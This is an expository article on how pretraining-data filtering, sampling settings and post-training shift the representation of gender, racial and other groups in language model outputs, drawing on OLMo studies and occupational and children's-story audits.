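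Lucy and colleagues tested ten filters and found that the five model-based quality filters worked partly as topic filters. Discarding the lowest-scoring tenth of pages under a GPT-3-style filter removed 33% of home inspectors' pages, while correspondents and game developers did well. A classifier trained on Wikipedia alone removed 19% of the pages of people who called themselves "mama". Pages linked to less prestigious occupations scored lower, although the relationship was small. Nearly every filter favoured individuals over organisations, although Lucy and colleagues had expected organisations to do better because they have editors and professional writers.

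Filters that select for English remove pages from some regions more often than others. One filter was 2.4 times as likely to remove a page associated with Eastern Asia as a page associated with Northern Europe. Some of the removed pages were in two languages, but others were English pages with many foreign names. A country's wealth had no significant relationship with the scores its pages received.

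Quality filters can favour the less powerful group. When Stranisci and Hardmeier trained such a filter on pages popular with Reddit users, it removed 44% of the mentions of men and 33% of the mentions of women. This raised women's share from 21% to 25%, a much bigger change than the decrease caused by the blocklist. Such filters can therefore favour writers from wealthy areas and still increase women's share of the mentions in a corpus.

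### What recent documentation discloses

*Olmo 3* draws its web text from 252.6 billion Common Crawl documents. A blocklist of spam and adult sites, rules about length, symbols and repetition, and an English-only filter remove 84.6% of them, and removing duplicates leaves 9.7 billion. The developers then sort the pages into 24 topics and 20 levels of quality, using a quality classifier whose examples of good text come largely from chatbot conversations and a collection of simple explanations. To choose the mix of topics, they train many tiny models on different mixes and use the results to predict which mix would do best on a set of tests. The chosen mix has far more science and software than the web does. The weight given to a page about family life therefore depends on how well pages of its kind prepare a model for tests of coding, mathematics and general knowledge.

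*Olmo 3* gives an unusually thorough account of its corpus, which anyone can download, but counting pages by topic and quality does not show who wrote them or whom they describe. Other open corpora come with similar accounts. *FLUX* (2026) lists what each filter removed, down to rules that affect less than 0.01% of the text, and reports that 8.84% of the text remained before duplicates were removed. *FineWeb2* (2025), a corpus for languages other than English, starts from the roughly 60% of Common Crawl documents that failed FineWeb's English test. An English-only corpus excludes all of these documents, and with them most of what their writers wrote about their own societies.

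Word lists are still in use. *From Data to Device* (2026), on a German model, describes using them to remove profanity. *Raising Bars, Not Parameters* (2026), on a Hindi model, and *Tucano 2 Cool* (2026), on Portuguese models, describe a more useful approach. Both teams gave each document a toxicity score and published the high-scoring ones as a separate set instead of deleting them. The Hindi set contains 498,892 documents, 0.6% of the total, and anyone can check which groups appear in it.

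Strict filtering may not be necessary. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) reports that DCLM-Baseline, a well-known filtering recipe, keeps only 2.1% of the original text, and that pretraining is "surprisingly resilient" to the kind of text such recipes remove.

Commercial developers disclose much less. Stranisci and Hardmeier surveyed 55 technical reports and found that some, including those for GPT-4, Claude and DeepSeek-V3, did not describe filters for harmful text. Google's report on its Gemma models covered the subject in a few generic lines.

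### Mentions are not people

Even a complete corpus would not accurately show how common things are, because writers choose what to mention. People seldom call a banana yellow, but they nearly always mention the colour of a blue one. This difference between how often something occurs and how often people write about it is called reporting bias.

Suppose a newspaper mentions 1,000 surgeons, 300 of them women. If its writers add "female" for 20% of the women and "male" for 2% of the men, it will print "female surgeon" 60 times and "male surgeon" 14 times. Anyone who counted only these phrases would conclude that 81% of surgeons are women. But the plain word "surgeon" would refer to a woman only 26% of the time, because that count excludes the labelled women. An open prompt normally uses the plain word, so labelling women more often than men could make women rarer in a model's stories, even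 though the newspaper covered them in proportion.

Ju, Ulrich and Williams (2024), in *Are Female Carpenters like Blue Bananas?*, tested whether writers behave this way. They searched 119 billion words of Reddit discussions and 3 billion words of Wikipedia for 37 occupations, and used a parser to find every case where a word such as "male" or "female" directly described the occupation. They took the actual proportions of men and women in each occupation from 2023 US labour statistics. If writers mention gender because it is surprising, "female" should be more common with jobs that men dominate and "male" with jobs that women dominate.

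The surprise account predicted the data poorly. An occupation's gender imbalance, in either direction, barely predicted how often writers mentioned gender (correlations of 0.13 on Reddit and −0.12 in Wikipedia). Women's share of the occupation was a better predictor on Reddit, with a correlation of about 0.5. Redditors used "male" more often with jobs that women dominate, as the surprise account predicts, but they also used "female" more often with those jobs. Ju and colleagues suggest that people think of such jobs as more gendered in general. They also noticed that many Reddit comments about female nurses, for example, were derogatory or sexual. Wikipedia showed no strong pattern of either kind.

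The first of these tests is weaker than it looks because few carpenters are women, so the total number of labels for carpenters would be small even if writers labelled every woman. The finding about "female" on Reddit is harder to explain by surprise. No single correction would convert counts of mentions into counts of people, since the bias differs between two sites that are both sources of text for language models. Counting pronouns avoids some of this bias, because a writer who uses "she" usually isn't drawing attention to gender. But pronoun counts still measure mentions, and one famous surgeon can account for thousands of them.

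### Groups that the statistics barely count

For some groups, researchers have neither enough text nor a usable reference to compare it with. Ju and colleagues planned to include non-binary people but dropped the category after finding only 40 cases of an occupation described as "non-binary" in Wikipedia and 101 on Reddit. The labour statistics could not have served as a reference either, because the survey behind them records only men and women. Lucy and colleagues found about 21 websites, out of 10.3 million, whose "about" pages mainly used neopronouns such as "xe". Many non-binary people use "they", but a simple count can't distinguish this use from "they" for several people or for someone whose gender the writer doesn't know.

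One response is to measure representation without population data. In *Gender Inclusivity Fairness Index (GIFI)*, Shan, Diana and Zhou (2025) propose tests that cover eleven sets of pronouns, including nine besides "he" and "she". In two of the tests, a model continues a sentence such as "My friend is a doctor", and its score depends on how evenly its answers are spread across the pronouns. Shan and colleagues leave "they" out of these two tests because models use it so often that it would dominate the results. A model that wrote "he" and "she" half the time each would score about 0.6. To score 1, it would have to use "thon" as often as "she", which doesn't match any population. The tests do show whether a model ever produces the rarer pronouns.

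Small Indigenous populations raise a similar problem that a better questionnaire can't fully solve. A people of 5,000 in a country of 50 million makes up 0.01% of residents, so a labour survey of 100,000 people would include about ten of them, too few to estimate what share are surgeons or teachers. The survey's publishers would probably merge them into a broader category, and a model's outputs could match that category's share without ever mentioning this people. Their own writing may be in a language that an English-language filter discards, or may mix that language with English on the same page.

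Generating more stories is of limited help because the group is so small. Even if a model matched the population exactly, a thousand stories with one character each would have a 90% chance of including nobody from this group. A complete absence would be good evidence of underrepresentation only after about 30,000 stories. Researchers can explicitly request a character from the group and study the portrayal, but this doesn't measure how often the model includes the group unprompted.

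## What training and sampling do to group shares

A model that has learned the proportions in its corpus perfectly will reproduce them in its stories only if the program samples each word with exactly the probability the model assigns. Many programs pick likely words more often than that, and tuning changes the probabilities themselves. Either can turn a group's moderate majority in the corpus into nearly all of the characters in the stories.

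### From 60/40 to 100/0

Suppose the next word in a story will determine a surgeon's gender, and the model assigns a 60% probability to a man and 40% to a woman. Always choosing the most likely word would make the surgeon a man every time.

Most programs draw at random instead, but they can first adjust the odds with a setting called the temperature. At temperature *T*, the program raises each probability to the power 1/*T* and rescales the results to add up to one. A temperature of 1 changes nothing. A temperature of 0.5 squares the probabilities, which gives 0.36 for the man and 0.16 for the woman. Since 0.36/(0.36 + 0.16) is about 0.69, the split becomes 69/31.

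The same rule costs smaller groups much more. The table shows what remains of a minority's share when there are only two options.

| Temperature | Minority of 40% | Minority of 20% | Minority of 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 40% | 20% | 5% |
| 0.7 | 36% | 12% | 1.5% |
| 0.5 | 31% | 6% | 0.3% |
| 0.2 | 12% | 0.1% | almost 0 |
| Always the likeliest word | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Some programs also discard unlikely words. In top-p sampling with a threshold of 90%, the program keeps words from most to least likely until their probabilities add up to at least 90%, and drops the rest. A 60/40 split between two groups is unchanged, but with a 92/8 split the first group's word reaches the threshold alone, so the 8% group is dropped.

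These rules act on single words, and in a story a name often determines a character's gender. Suppose that, under a model's probabilities, 60% of surgeons are women, spread evenly over six first names, and 40% are men, spread evenly over two. Each woman's name then has a probability of 10% and each man's name 20%, so a program that always takes the most likely word picks a man's name. At a temperature of 0.5, the share of surgeons who are women falls from 60% to 43%.

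Characters also have more than one trait. If three unrelated traits each have a 60% majority, only 22% of people (0.6 cubed) are in the majority on all three, but a program that always chooses the likeliest option gives every character all three majority traits.

The effect may be small at moderate settings. In *How Far Can Bias Go?*, Thaler, Köksal and colleagues (2024) generated over three million texts about 220 occupations, using temperatures of 1.0 and 0.7 and two methods that drop unlikely words. These settings and the type of prompt together explained less than 3% of the variation in women's share. This roughly fits the table, since a temperature of 0.7 moves a 60/40 split by only four points, while women's share differs by tens of points between occupations.

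### Text about a group and text by a group

Sampling can't explain all the uniformity in models' answers, because the answers are also uniform at a temperature of 1. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024) offer two other explanations in *Large language models that replace human participants*, a study of whether models can stand in for people in surveys and user studies.

They argue first that web text rarely records its author's identity. A blind person's post about immigration usually doesn't mention blindness, so a model can't learn from it how blind people talk about immigration. When the words "blind person" do appear, the author may well be sighted. A model told to speak as a member of a group therefore tends to imitate what outsiders say about the group. They also argue that next-word training rewards likely answers, which discourages varied answers and erases differences within a group,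 such as those between Black and white women.

To test this, Wang and colleagues recruited 3,200 people in the United States and covered 16 identities based on race, gender, age and disability. Some participants answered as themselves, and others answered as they imagined a member of another group would. Four models from 2023 (GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Llama-2-Chat and Wizard Vicuna Uncensored) were instructed to answer the same open-ended questions from the perspective of someone with a given identity. Wang and colleagues collected 100 answers per question from each group and each source.

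One question was what it is like to be a member of a given group in American society. Four models and six measures of similarity gave 24 comparisons for each identity. The models' answers were significantly closer to outsiders' imitations than to members' own answers in 23 of the 24 comparisons for white people, 18 for people with impaired vision and 16 for non-binary people. On political questions, the same was true in 32 of 48 comparisons for non-binary people, 27 each for people with impaired vision and Generation Z, and 26 for women, but only 15 for white people. Tasks such as judging whether a message was offensive showed no such effect.

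So the misportrayal was far from universal. After seeing the results, Wang and colleagues suggested that it affects groups that outsiders comment on more than members do, and that white people, for instance, seldom mention their own race. Another experiment supports the first argument more directly. Authors' names appear alongside their text much more often than their group labels do, so answers prompted by a name should draw more on what members write themselves. When Wang and colleagues replaced the label "Black man" with a name such as Darnell Pierre, the answers usually moved closer to those of Black participants. The same was true for Black women.

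The narrowing was much more consistent, with the models' answers less varied than people's for nearly every model, identity and measure. When Wang and colleagues sorted the answers into five categories, 100 answers from either GPT model typically covered only three. Participants classified their own answers while GPT-3.5 classified the models', so the comparison is not exact, but measures based on the text itself also showed less variety in the models' answers. Raising GPT-4's temperature to 1.4 made it incoherent, and its answers were still less varied in meaning than people's.

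The second argument explains this narrowing less well than it may seem to, because the next-word penalty is lowest when the model matches the proportions in the corpus. Giving all the probability to the majority answer would raise the penalty. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) makes a similar point about tuning on example answers, which uses the same kind of penalty. It reports that some models are too uniform and others too varied, depending on the model and the data, and that further tuning can bring both kinds closer to the target.

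All four models in the experiment had also been tuned in some way, and Wang and colleagues attribute the extra uniformity of the GPT models to this tuning. They included Wizard Vicuna because its makers had removed moralising answers from its tuning data, but it had still learned from example answers. The experiment therefore can't establish that next-word prediction caused the models' narrow answers.

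Some groups may lose more variety than others. In *Large Language Models Portray Socially Subordinate Groups as More Homogeneous*, Lee, Montgomery and Lai (2024) had GPT-3.5 write 52,000 short texts about men and women from four American racial and ethnic groups. Texts about African Americans were more alike than texts about white Americans by 0.33 standard deviations, and the difference for Hispanic Americans was 0.18. Texts about women and men differed by only 0.04. The characters from a group can therefore be less varied even when the group has its full share of them.

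### How preference tuning magnifies a majority

Preference tuning offers a stronger explanation for near unanimity. Besides rewarding answers that people prefer, it penalises the model for moving away from its earlier odds. A number, β, sets the strength of this penalty, and developers typically choose a value between 0.01 and 0.1. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, derive where such training ends up. If a fraction *p* of raters prefers the first of two answers, then in the fully trained model

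new odds = old odds × (*p* / (1 − *p*))^(1/β).

Suppose the old odds are even and β is 0.1. If 80% of raters prefer the first answer, its odds become 4 to the tenth power, or about a million to one. If 60% prefer it, its odds become 1.5 to the tenth power, or about 58 to one, so the model gives that answer 98% of the time. Even if only 52% prefer it, the model gives it 69% of the time.

This formula magnifies the majority preference among raters, which may differ from the majority in the corpus. If raters are evenly divided about the surgeon's gender, tuning does not change the share of surgeons who are women. But suppose that 20% of an untuned model's surgeons are women and 60% of raters prefer the story with the woman. The odds that a surgeon is a woman become 0.25 × 58, so about 94% of the surgeons are women after tuning. A group can go from underrepresented to heavily overrepresented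 without anyone having chosen a target for its share.

The formula describes the end point of training, and developers usually stop earlier. It also assumes that raters compare two answers directly, but real raters compare whole stories and may care far more about the plot than about the surgeon. Still, the repetition is easy to see in practice. Slocum and colleagues tuned a small model, Mistral 7B, on a standard set of human preferences and had it write a hundred two-sentence stories about a doctor and a close relative. The doctor's name, gender and relationship to the patient often repeated from story to story. Raising the temperature to 1.4 made the stories more varied but filled some with nonsense words. Slocum and colleagues also proposed a training method that acts like a temperature on whole texts instead of single words, which added variety with much less damage.

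Reinforcement learning, or training on scored answers, can narrow output even when raters agree. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that maximising the average reward is enough to cause this. If stories with one kind of character score 0.51 and stories with another kind score 0.50, the model gets the highest average by writing only the first kind.

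The largest loss of variety can also come before preference tuning. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) compared 13 versions of the open model OLMo 3 on 15 tasks. In the version for ordinary conversation, tuning on examples removed 38% of the original variety in meaning, preference tuning removed 23% and reinforcement learning removed 5%. In the version that writes out its reasoning, tuning on examples removed 62%, and the later stages changed little. Karouzos and colleagues link this loss to the examples, which came from only two other models. These figures measure variety in the meaning of whole answers and don't show which characters disappeared.

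### One model family, stage by stage

The Allen Institute for AI publishes its OLMo models after each stage of training, so researchers can see when a group's share changes. Thaler and colleagues studied the first OLMo, from 2024, and its training corpus. They searched up to 100,000 documents for each of 220 occupations and counted how often male and female words appeared in the same sentence as the occupation. Female words outnumbered male words for only 28 occupations, and women's share in the text was generally below their share of the jobs.

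The untuned model slightly widened this gap. In architecture and engineering, women's share of its output was 7 percentage points below their share in the corpus. Tuning reversed the gap. In the same field, women's share was 21 points above the corpus level after tuning on examples and 51 points above it after preference tuning.

Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026), in *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, tested the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 before tuning and after each of three stages: tuning on examples, preference tuning, and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. Each time, they had the model write stories about people in 15 occupations, with and without a university education, at four sampling temperatures. Another language model then classified the main character in each of the 9,600 stories as male, female or unstated. This classifier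 was right for 90.5% of a separate set of stories whose prompts specified the character's gender.

Gadhia and colleagues found that even before tuning, OLMo 3 made its characters women more often than US labour statistics would suggest in nearly all of the 84 occupations they checked, whereas the untuned version of the first OLMo underrepresented women. The two models were trained on different corpora, and the studies used different prompts. Thaler and colleagues gave the first OLMo's untuned version openings such as "On a typical day, the", followed by the occupation. Gadhia and colleagues asked OLMo 3 to write a personal narrative and fill in missing details such as name, gender and ethnicity, which may itself encourage less conventional characters. They did not measure women's share in OLMo 3's pretraining corpus, so their results can't show whether pretraining amplified or reduced it.

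Compared with the untuned model, the odds of a female character were 2.31 times as high after tuning on examples, 2.77 times as high after preference tuning and 3.14 times as high after reinforcement learning. For an occupation that started at 50% women, that means 70%, 73% and 76%. The first increase is statistically well established, but the further increases after the next two stages are much less certain because the confidence intervals overlap widely (1.72 to 3.11, 1.65 to 4.65 and 2.14 to 4.62, in the same order).

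Tuning raised the number of women but left the stereotypes about occupations largely in place. Compared with the odds that an artist was a woman, the odds were 0.006 times as high for a carpenter and 8.2 times as high for a secretary. If 80% of artists in the untuned model's stories were women, about 2% of carpenters would be. Tuning multiplied the odds by 3.14, which would raise the share of women to 93% among artists and 7% among carpenters.

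Such associations seem to form early. Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, examined over 780 saved versions of several open models, including the earlier OLMo 2. They measured how often a model gave a higher probability to a stereotyped sentence than to a matching one that contradicted the stereotype. In the smallest OLMo 2, this preference rose most sharply in the first 7% of pretraining and changed little afterwards, including during tuning. It was also stronger where the stereotyped words occurred together more often in the corpus. These tests don't measure group shares, but the results are consistent with the idea that pretraining largely determines which jobs a model associates with men or women, while tuning shifts the overall level.

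Temperature had a visible effect over the wider range that Gadhia and colleagues used. They estimated that raising it from 0.2 to 1.0 multiplied the odds of a female character by about 0.39, which would reduce an 80% share of women to 61%. A decrease would be expected where women were already the majority, since a low temperature exaggerates any majority. Using low temperatures for consistency could therefore make a model's characters more uniformly female in one occupation and more uniformly male in another.

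A rise in women's share did not guarantee that stories about women were as varied as stories about men. When the prompt stated the character's gender, each tuned version wrote more varied stories about men than the untuned model did, by 0.69 to 0.99 standard deviations. For women, the increase was only 0.27 after tuning on examples and was not statistically significant after the later stages. This gap between men and women largely disappeared when the prompt left the gender to the model. Any increase is surprising, because Karouzos and colleagues found large losses of variety in the same model family. However, the two studies used different tasks and settings, and Gadhia and colleagues included a temperature of 0.2, at which an untuned model may repeat itself.

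### Whether the tuning data explain the shift

Gadhia and colleagues also searched the 2.1 million examples used to tune OLMo 3's conversational version. Female words such as "she" and "mother" were 7.7% more common than male ones. If the characters had shifted in the same proportion, an occupation at 50% women would have moved to 52%, not 70%. Mentions of most of the 15 occupations were predominantly male, which would lower the share of women. Gadhia and colleagues conclude that neither count explains the change.

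This doesn't rule out the tuning data as the cause. The audit classified occupations using only the requests in the examples, although this kind of training normally teaches a model to write the answers. It also counted male and female words across the whole set, so it could easily miss a different balance in the small part that resembles a request for a story.

According to Karouzos and colleagues, the developers of the conversational version started from the version already tuned to write out its reasoning, rather than from the untuned model. That earlier version had learned from about 2.3 million other examples, which Gadhia and colleagues did not audit. Some of the shift that Gadhia and colleagues attribute to one set of examples may therefore come from an earlier set. Some may also come from the prompts, since the untuned model received a passage to continue and the tuned versions received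 an instruction. The three tuned versions got the same prompt, but the differences between them are uncertain.

The audit also did not cover the preference data, much of which involved no human raters. In the pairs that *Olmo 3* describes for the reasoning version, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen 3 model wrote the preferred answer and a 0.6-billion-parameter one wrote the rejected answer. The developers wanted a consistent difference in quality, but if the larger model also wrote about women more often than the smaller one, training on these pairs would favour female characters too. The conversational version used a related set of pairs, some of which a GPT model judged.

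There is some evidence of this kind of side effect in the first OLMo. Thaler and colleagues found that both the accepted and rejected answers in its preference data leaned male, with average imbalances of 12.8% and 20.4% respectively. Its example set was also 61% male, yet tuning on it raised women's share of the output. A set of examples can evidently raise a group's share even when it underrepresents that group, perhaps because the set is more balanced than the pretraining corpus.

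### How far this applies to closed models

Outside researchers can't repeat these experiments on a leading commercial model because the companies don't publish the intermediate versions or the tuning data. The 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 is also far smaller than those models, and Gadhia and colleagues tested only 15 occupations in English. Commercial developers may also have instructed raters or models to vary the people in stories, which would make it hard to isolate the effect of ordinary tuning.

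There are still reasons to expect a similar skew in closed models. OLMo 3's conversational examples include answers generated by GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1, so some of its skew towards female characters may have come from those models. Gadhia and colleagues also cite a 2025 master's thesis by Konstantina Timoleon, which found a similar skew towards women in commercial and open models relative to Swiss labour statistics.

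The direction of the shift is less likely to hold everywhere. *LLMs Mirror Country-Specific Gender Patterns If Asked* (2026) compared eight models' answers to direct questions about gender patterns with the media they generated. In seven of the eight, the generated media matched local patterns less well than their answers did, and shifted towards men. This shift was concentrated in local-language prompts in India and Nigeria. The one model that shifted towards women, UlizaLlama3, was trained on conversations that came mostly from pregnant women and new mothers. Another model with the same base architecture and a similar approach to local languages shifted strongly towards men.

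That contrast makes it risky to predict a closed model's group shares from OLMo 3's. A few million tuning examples can substantially change proportions learned from trillions of words, and this finding is more likely to apply to other models. A commercial model that overrepresents women in English stories could therefore have been trained on a corpus that underrepresents them, and readers could not tell this from its output alone.

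## Who appears in generated text

Researchers who can't inspect a commercial model's training data can still audit its output by counting the people it portrays and comparing each group's share with a reference figure. The main audits disagree about which groups are missing, probably in large part because the researchers requested different kinds of text.

### Stories about school, work and love

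*Laissez-Faire Harms* covers five models widely used in 2023: ChatGPT 3.5, ChatGPT 4, Claude 2.0, Llama 2 and PaLM 2. Between August and November of that year, the researchers collected 1,000 answers from each model to each of 100 prompts, for a total of 500,000 texts. The prompts asked for short stories about Americans in 50 situations: 15 at school, 15 at work and 20 involving romantic partners, friends or siblings. Each situation had a neutral version and one with a dominant and a subordinate character, such as a doctor who provides critical care for a patient. No prompt mentioned race, gender or sexual orientation.

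About 91% of the answers referred to people by first name only, so the researchers estimated race from names. Their main source was Florida's voter records, in which 27 million people had stated their race. If 80% of the voters with a given name are white and 12% are Black, a character with that name counts as 0.8 of a white character and 0.12 of a Black one. This avoids assigning an ambiguous name to a single group, but it also makes extreme results look less extreme. Even if every character in a model's stories were white, their names would add some Black characters to the count. The method therefore probably understates how often a model leaves a group out.

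The study found omission, subordination and stereotyping of every minority group it covered, including Black, Asian, Latino and Indigenous people. It reports that members of these groups were "hundreds to thousands of times" more likely to encounter a subordinated portrayal of their group than a representative or empowering one. Such a ratio can be very large simply because the better portrayals are rare. If the generated text contained 500 subordinate characters and one dominant character from a group, the ratio would be 500, and a second dominant character would halve it.

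### Profiles of invented workers

*Generating the Modal Worker*, presented in June 2026, is the most detailed audit of how models portray occupations. Researchers at Santa Clara University asked GPT-4, Gemini 2.5, DeepSeek V3.1 and Mistral-medium to generate profiles of people in 41 occupations in the United States. Each profile had seven fields: name, age, gender, ethnicity, salary, motivations and biography. Because of the ethnicity field, the researchers didn't have to guess anyone's race from a name, but the models had to state an ethnicity for every worker, whereas a generated story might not mention one.

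The researchers requested 10,000 profiles per occupation from three of the models and 1,000 from DeepSeek. Each request began a new conversation, so a model could not balance one profile against the last. These numbers come to about 1.27 million profiles, although the paper gives a total of over 1.5 million. The researchers compared the profiles with the US government's labour force survey for 2023, covering two genders and four racial and ethnic groups: White, Black, Asian and Hispanic.

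The profiles varied very little. For example, in the median occupation, the most common gender made up 100% of the profiles from DeepSeek and Mistral, 99% of those from GPT-4 and 89% of those from Gemini.

The researchers also used Shannon entropy, which takes the whole distribution into account. It is the sum of −*p* log₂ *p* over the groups, where *p* is each group's share. With two genders, it is 0 if everyone has the same gender, 1 for an even split and 0.47 for a 90/10 split. Entropy in the real occupations averaged 0.66, which corresponds to a split of about 83/17. The models' averages ranged from 0.15 for Mistral, or about 98/2, to 0.45 for Gemini.

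Race was less uniform. In the median occupation, the most common racial group made up 97% of DeepSeek's profiles, 86% of Mistral's, 79% of GPT-4's and 62% of Gemini's. Gemini's racial entropy, a measure of variety, was 1.26, close to the workforce's 1.32 (an even split among four groups gives 2). Despite this similar variety, Gemini got the proportions wrong in some occupations, where 99.9% of its housekeepers and 96% of its cooks were Hispanic.

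In 27 of the 164 combinations of model and occupation, the model's profiles reversed the real gender majority, and in 20 of these women became the majority. Women are 23% of American chefs, but most of the chefs in each of the four models' profiles were women. Women are 15% of real engineers but were 78% of the engineers in Gemini's profiles. Tuning may explain some of this overrepresentation of women, as it did in OLMo 3.

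### Uniform shifts and exaggerated differences

A model can shift a group's share by a similar amount in every occupation, or it can exaggerate the differences between occupations. Suppose women make up 20% of one occupation and 80% of another. A uniform shift might turn these figures into 30% and 90%, while exaggeration might turn them into 10% and 90%. Exaggeration leaves the average at 50% in this example, so a researcher who looked only at averages would miss it.

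To separate the two effects, the researchers fitted a curve for each group that predicts its share of an occupation's generated profiles from its share of the occupation's real workers. The curve is S-shaped because a share can't fall below 0% or rise above 100%. Its height at the group's median share gives the shift. Its steepness measures exaggeration. A slope of 1 means differences between occupations are about as large in the profiles as in the workforce, and a higher slope means the models exaggerate them. The table gives the results for the four models together.

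| Group | Average gap over all occupations (points) | Gap at the group's median share (points) | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | −31 | −32 | 2.13 |
| Black | −9 | −11 | 0.11 |
| Hispanic | +17 | +9 | 1.43 |
| Asian | +12 | +3 | 3.10 |
| Women | small surplus | −6 | 1.17 |

The two columns of gaps differ because a few extreme occupations can shift the average gap a lot without affecting the gap in a typical occupation. Suppose a model makes 3% of workers Asian in nine occupations where the real share is 6%, and 90% in a tenth where the real share is 10%. The average gap is then a surplus of 5.3 points, although the model underrepresents Asian workers in nine of the ten occupations. In the audit, Mistral similarly overrepresented Asian people among biologists by 87 points, and DeepSeek did so among librarians by 82, but at the median share both models underrepresented Asian workers by about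 4 points. GPT-4 underrepresented them by 3 points at the median share, and only Gemini overrepresented them, by 13.

For women, even the direction of the shift depends on the analysis, and the negative figure in the table is misleading. When the researchers analysed the models separately, three had a surplus of women of 7 to 11 points at the median share, and only Gemini had a shortfall. All these estimates use robust regression, which gives less weight to occupations that fit the curve badly. In the ordinary regressions, the fitted share of women was between 37% and 47% for every model, against a real share of about 36%. The overall shortfall of 6 points therefore seems to depend on the choice of method. The significance tests published with the shifts can't confirm the shortfall, since they compare the fitted share with 50% rather than with the real share.

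The shortage of Black workers doesn't depend on the method. The fitted share at the median was about 0.3%, against a real share of about 11%, for a representation ratio of 0.03. Ordinary regression put the fitted share at 2% or less for each of the four models. The slope of 0.11 means that the models flattened the differences between occupations, which they did by leaving Black workers out of nearly all of them. GPT-4's few exceptions included security guards and bus drivers, about a third of whom are Black in reality.

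*Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* (Dhingra, 2026) treats the erasure and stereotyping of groups as two results of the same uniformity in models' output. The profiles fit this description. If a model makes nearly every housekeeper Hispanic, it stereotypes Hispanic people and leaves everyone else out of the occupation.

The profiles also show almost no gender pay gap. In the occupations with usable earnings data, American men earned a median of $7,592 a year more than women. The median gap was zero for three of the models and $750 for Gemini. This comparison covers only occupations in which a model generated both men and women, between 11 and 24 per model. Old text probably does not explain the missing gap, because the American pay gap was wider in the past.

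All these results come from one prompt, run at each model's default temperature. The researchers suggest that asking for "a random" engineer instead of "a typical" one might produce more variety, but providers have since retired some of the model versions needed to test this.

### Counting Hispanic workers twice

The reported shortfall of White workers is partly an artefact of how US statistics classify people. The labour force survey records Hispanic ethnicity and race separately, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Race and Hispanic or Latino Ethnicity* page. A Hispanic woman who describes her race as White therefore counts towards both the Hispanic and the White totals. The models gave more than 99% of their workers a single label, so a worker labelled Hispanic generally did not also count as White.

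According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, White people made up 76% of the labour force in 2023 and Hispanic people 19%. Because 89% of the Hispanic workers were White, about 17 of the 76 percentage points are people counted in both groups. If a model matched the labour force perfectly but labelled these people only as Hispanic, it would seem to underrepresent White workers by about 17 points.

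The audit's averages give a rough estimate of the effect across its 41 occupations. If the workforce figures and the models' figures each totaled 100%, the four groups' surpluses and shortfalls would sum to zero. Instead, they sum to −11 points (−31 − 9 + 17 + 12), so the workforce figures must total about 111% on average. Most of the excess consists of Hispanic people whom the survey also counts as White. Without this double counting, the shortfall of White workers would still be substantial, at about 20 points instead of 31.

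The overlap between race and ethnicity can matter a lot for a single occupation. Official figures show that 74% of housekeepers are White and 52% are Hispanic. If 89% of Hispanic housekeepers are White, as in the labour force as a whole, only about 28% of housekeepers are White and not Hispanic. A model that makes every housekeeper Hispanic would then leave out this smaller group, rather than the White majority that the 74% figure suggests. It would still overrepresent Hispanic housekeepers by 48 points. The shortage of Black workers would hardly change, because only 5% of Hispanic workers are Black.

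The audit's claim that the models almost completely erased mixed-race identity, with shortfalls of 10 to 40 percentage points, fails this check. The audit calculates the real multiracial share of an occupation by adding the four groups' shares and subtracting 100. For cooks, the shares are 69.1%, 17.2%, 7.0% and 39.6%, which leaves 33%. But the survey counts people who report two or more races separately and excludes them from the White, Black and Asian totals. The 33% therefore consists of Hispanic people counted twice, not people with, say, one Black and one White parent. *Generating the Modal Worker* acknowledges in an appendix that Hispanic workers account for most of the overlap. People of two or more races were 2% of the labour force in 2023, so a typical shortfall could be no more than a few points.

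Correcting for the overlap doesn't remove the surpluses of Hispanic and Asian workers, although *Laissez-Faire Harms* found omission of both groups. Newer models could explain part of this conflict, but GPT-4 was in both audits, and in the later one it overrepresented Hispanic workers by 5 points at the median share. The format of the request may matter more, because a form with an ethnicity field requires a label every time, while a story can leave ethnicity unstated and give the character a common first name, which the earlier audit's method would count as mostly white. The earlier audit also included students, friends and couples, for whom occupational stereotypes are less relevant.

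### Female animals in children's stories

In *Animal characters*, Melanie Walsh (2025) of the University of Washington studied the animals in about 300 popular picture books from roughly the past seventy years and reported that male animals were twice as common as female ones. The Pudding (2025), an online magazine that worked with Walsh, also asked more than 1,300 people to continue a story about a talking animal, without telling them the experiment's purpose. This work led Walsh and two students to ask what AI models would write (University of Washington, 2026).

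Finkley, Li and Walsh (2026), in *Neutrality Bites*, gave six models nearly the same task. Each model had to continue a line in which an animal says it must go somewhere, and then arrives. The researchers varied the animal (bear, bird, cat, dog, mouse, pig or rabbit), the destination (farm, kitchen, river or store) and the temperature, and collected 50 stories for each combination, 23,800 in all. They used software to find the pronouns referring to the animal. Because no demographic data exist for fictional animals, they used the stories written by people as the reference.

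| Writer | Female | Male | "It", "they" or no pronoun |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 13.4% | 39.8% | 46.7% |
| All models | 2.2% | 40.6% | 57.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3.8% | 34.3% | 62.0% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 3.2% | 11.5% | 85.3% |
| GPT-4o | 2.8% | 40.2% | 57.0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 1.8% | 65.2% | 33.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.7% | 62.7% | 35.6% |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 | 0.2% | 27.9% | 71.9% |

Only 513 of the 23,800 stories had a female animal, and about half of those were about cats. Of the 3,400 stories about bears, 8 had a female bear. GPT-5.1 made its animals male much more often than the older GPT-4o did, so newer models from the same company don't necessarily do better.

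Finkley and colleagues conclude that models were a sixth as likely as people to write a female character. This slightly overstates the difference, because people wrote only about the river, where the models used female pronouns somewhat more often than elsewhere. In the river stories, 2.8% of the models' animals were female, about a fifth of the human figure. Among river animals with a stated gender, 8% of the models' were female, compared with 25% of people's. In the picture books, about a third were female.

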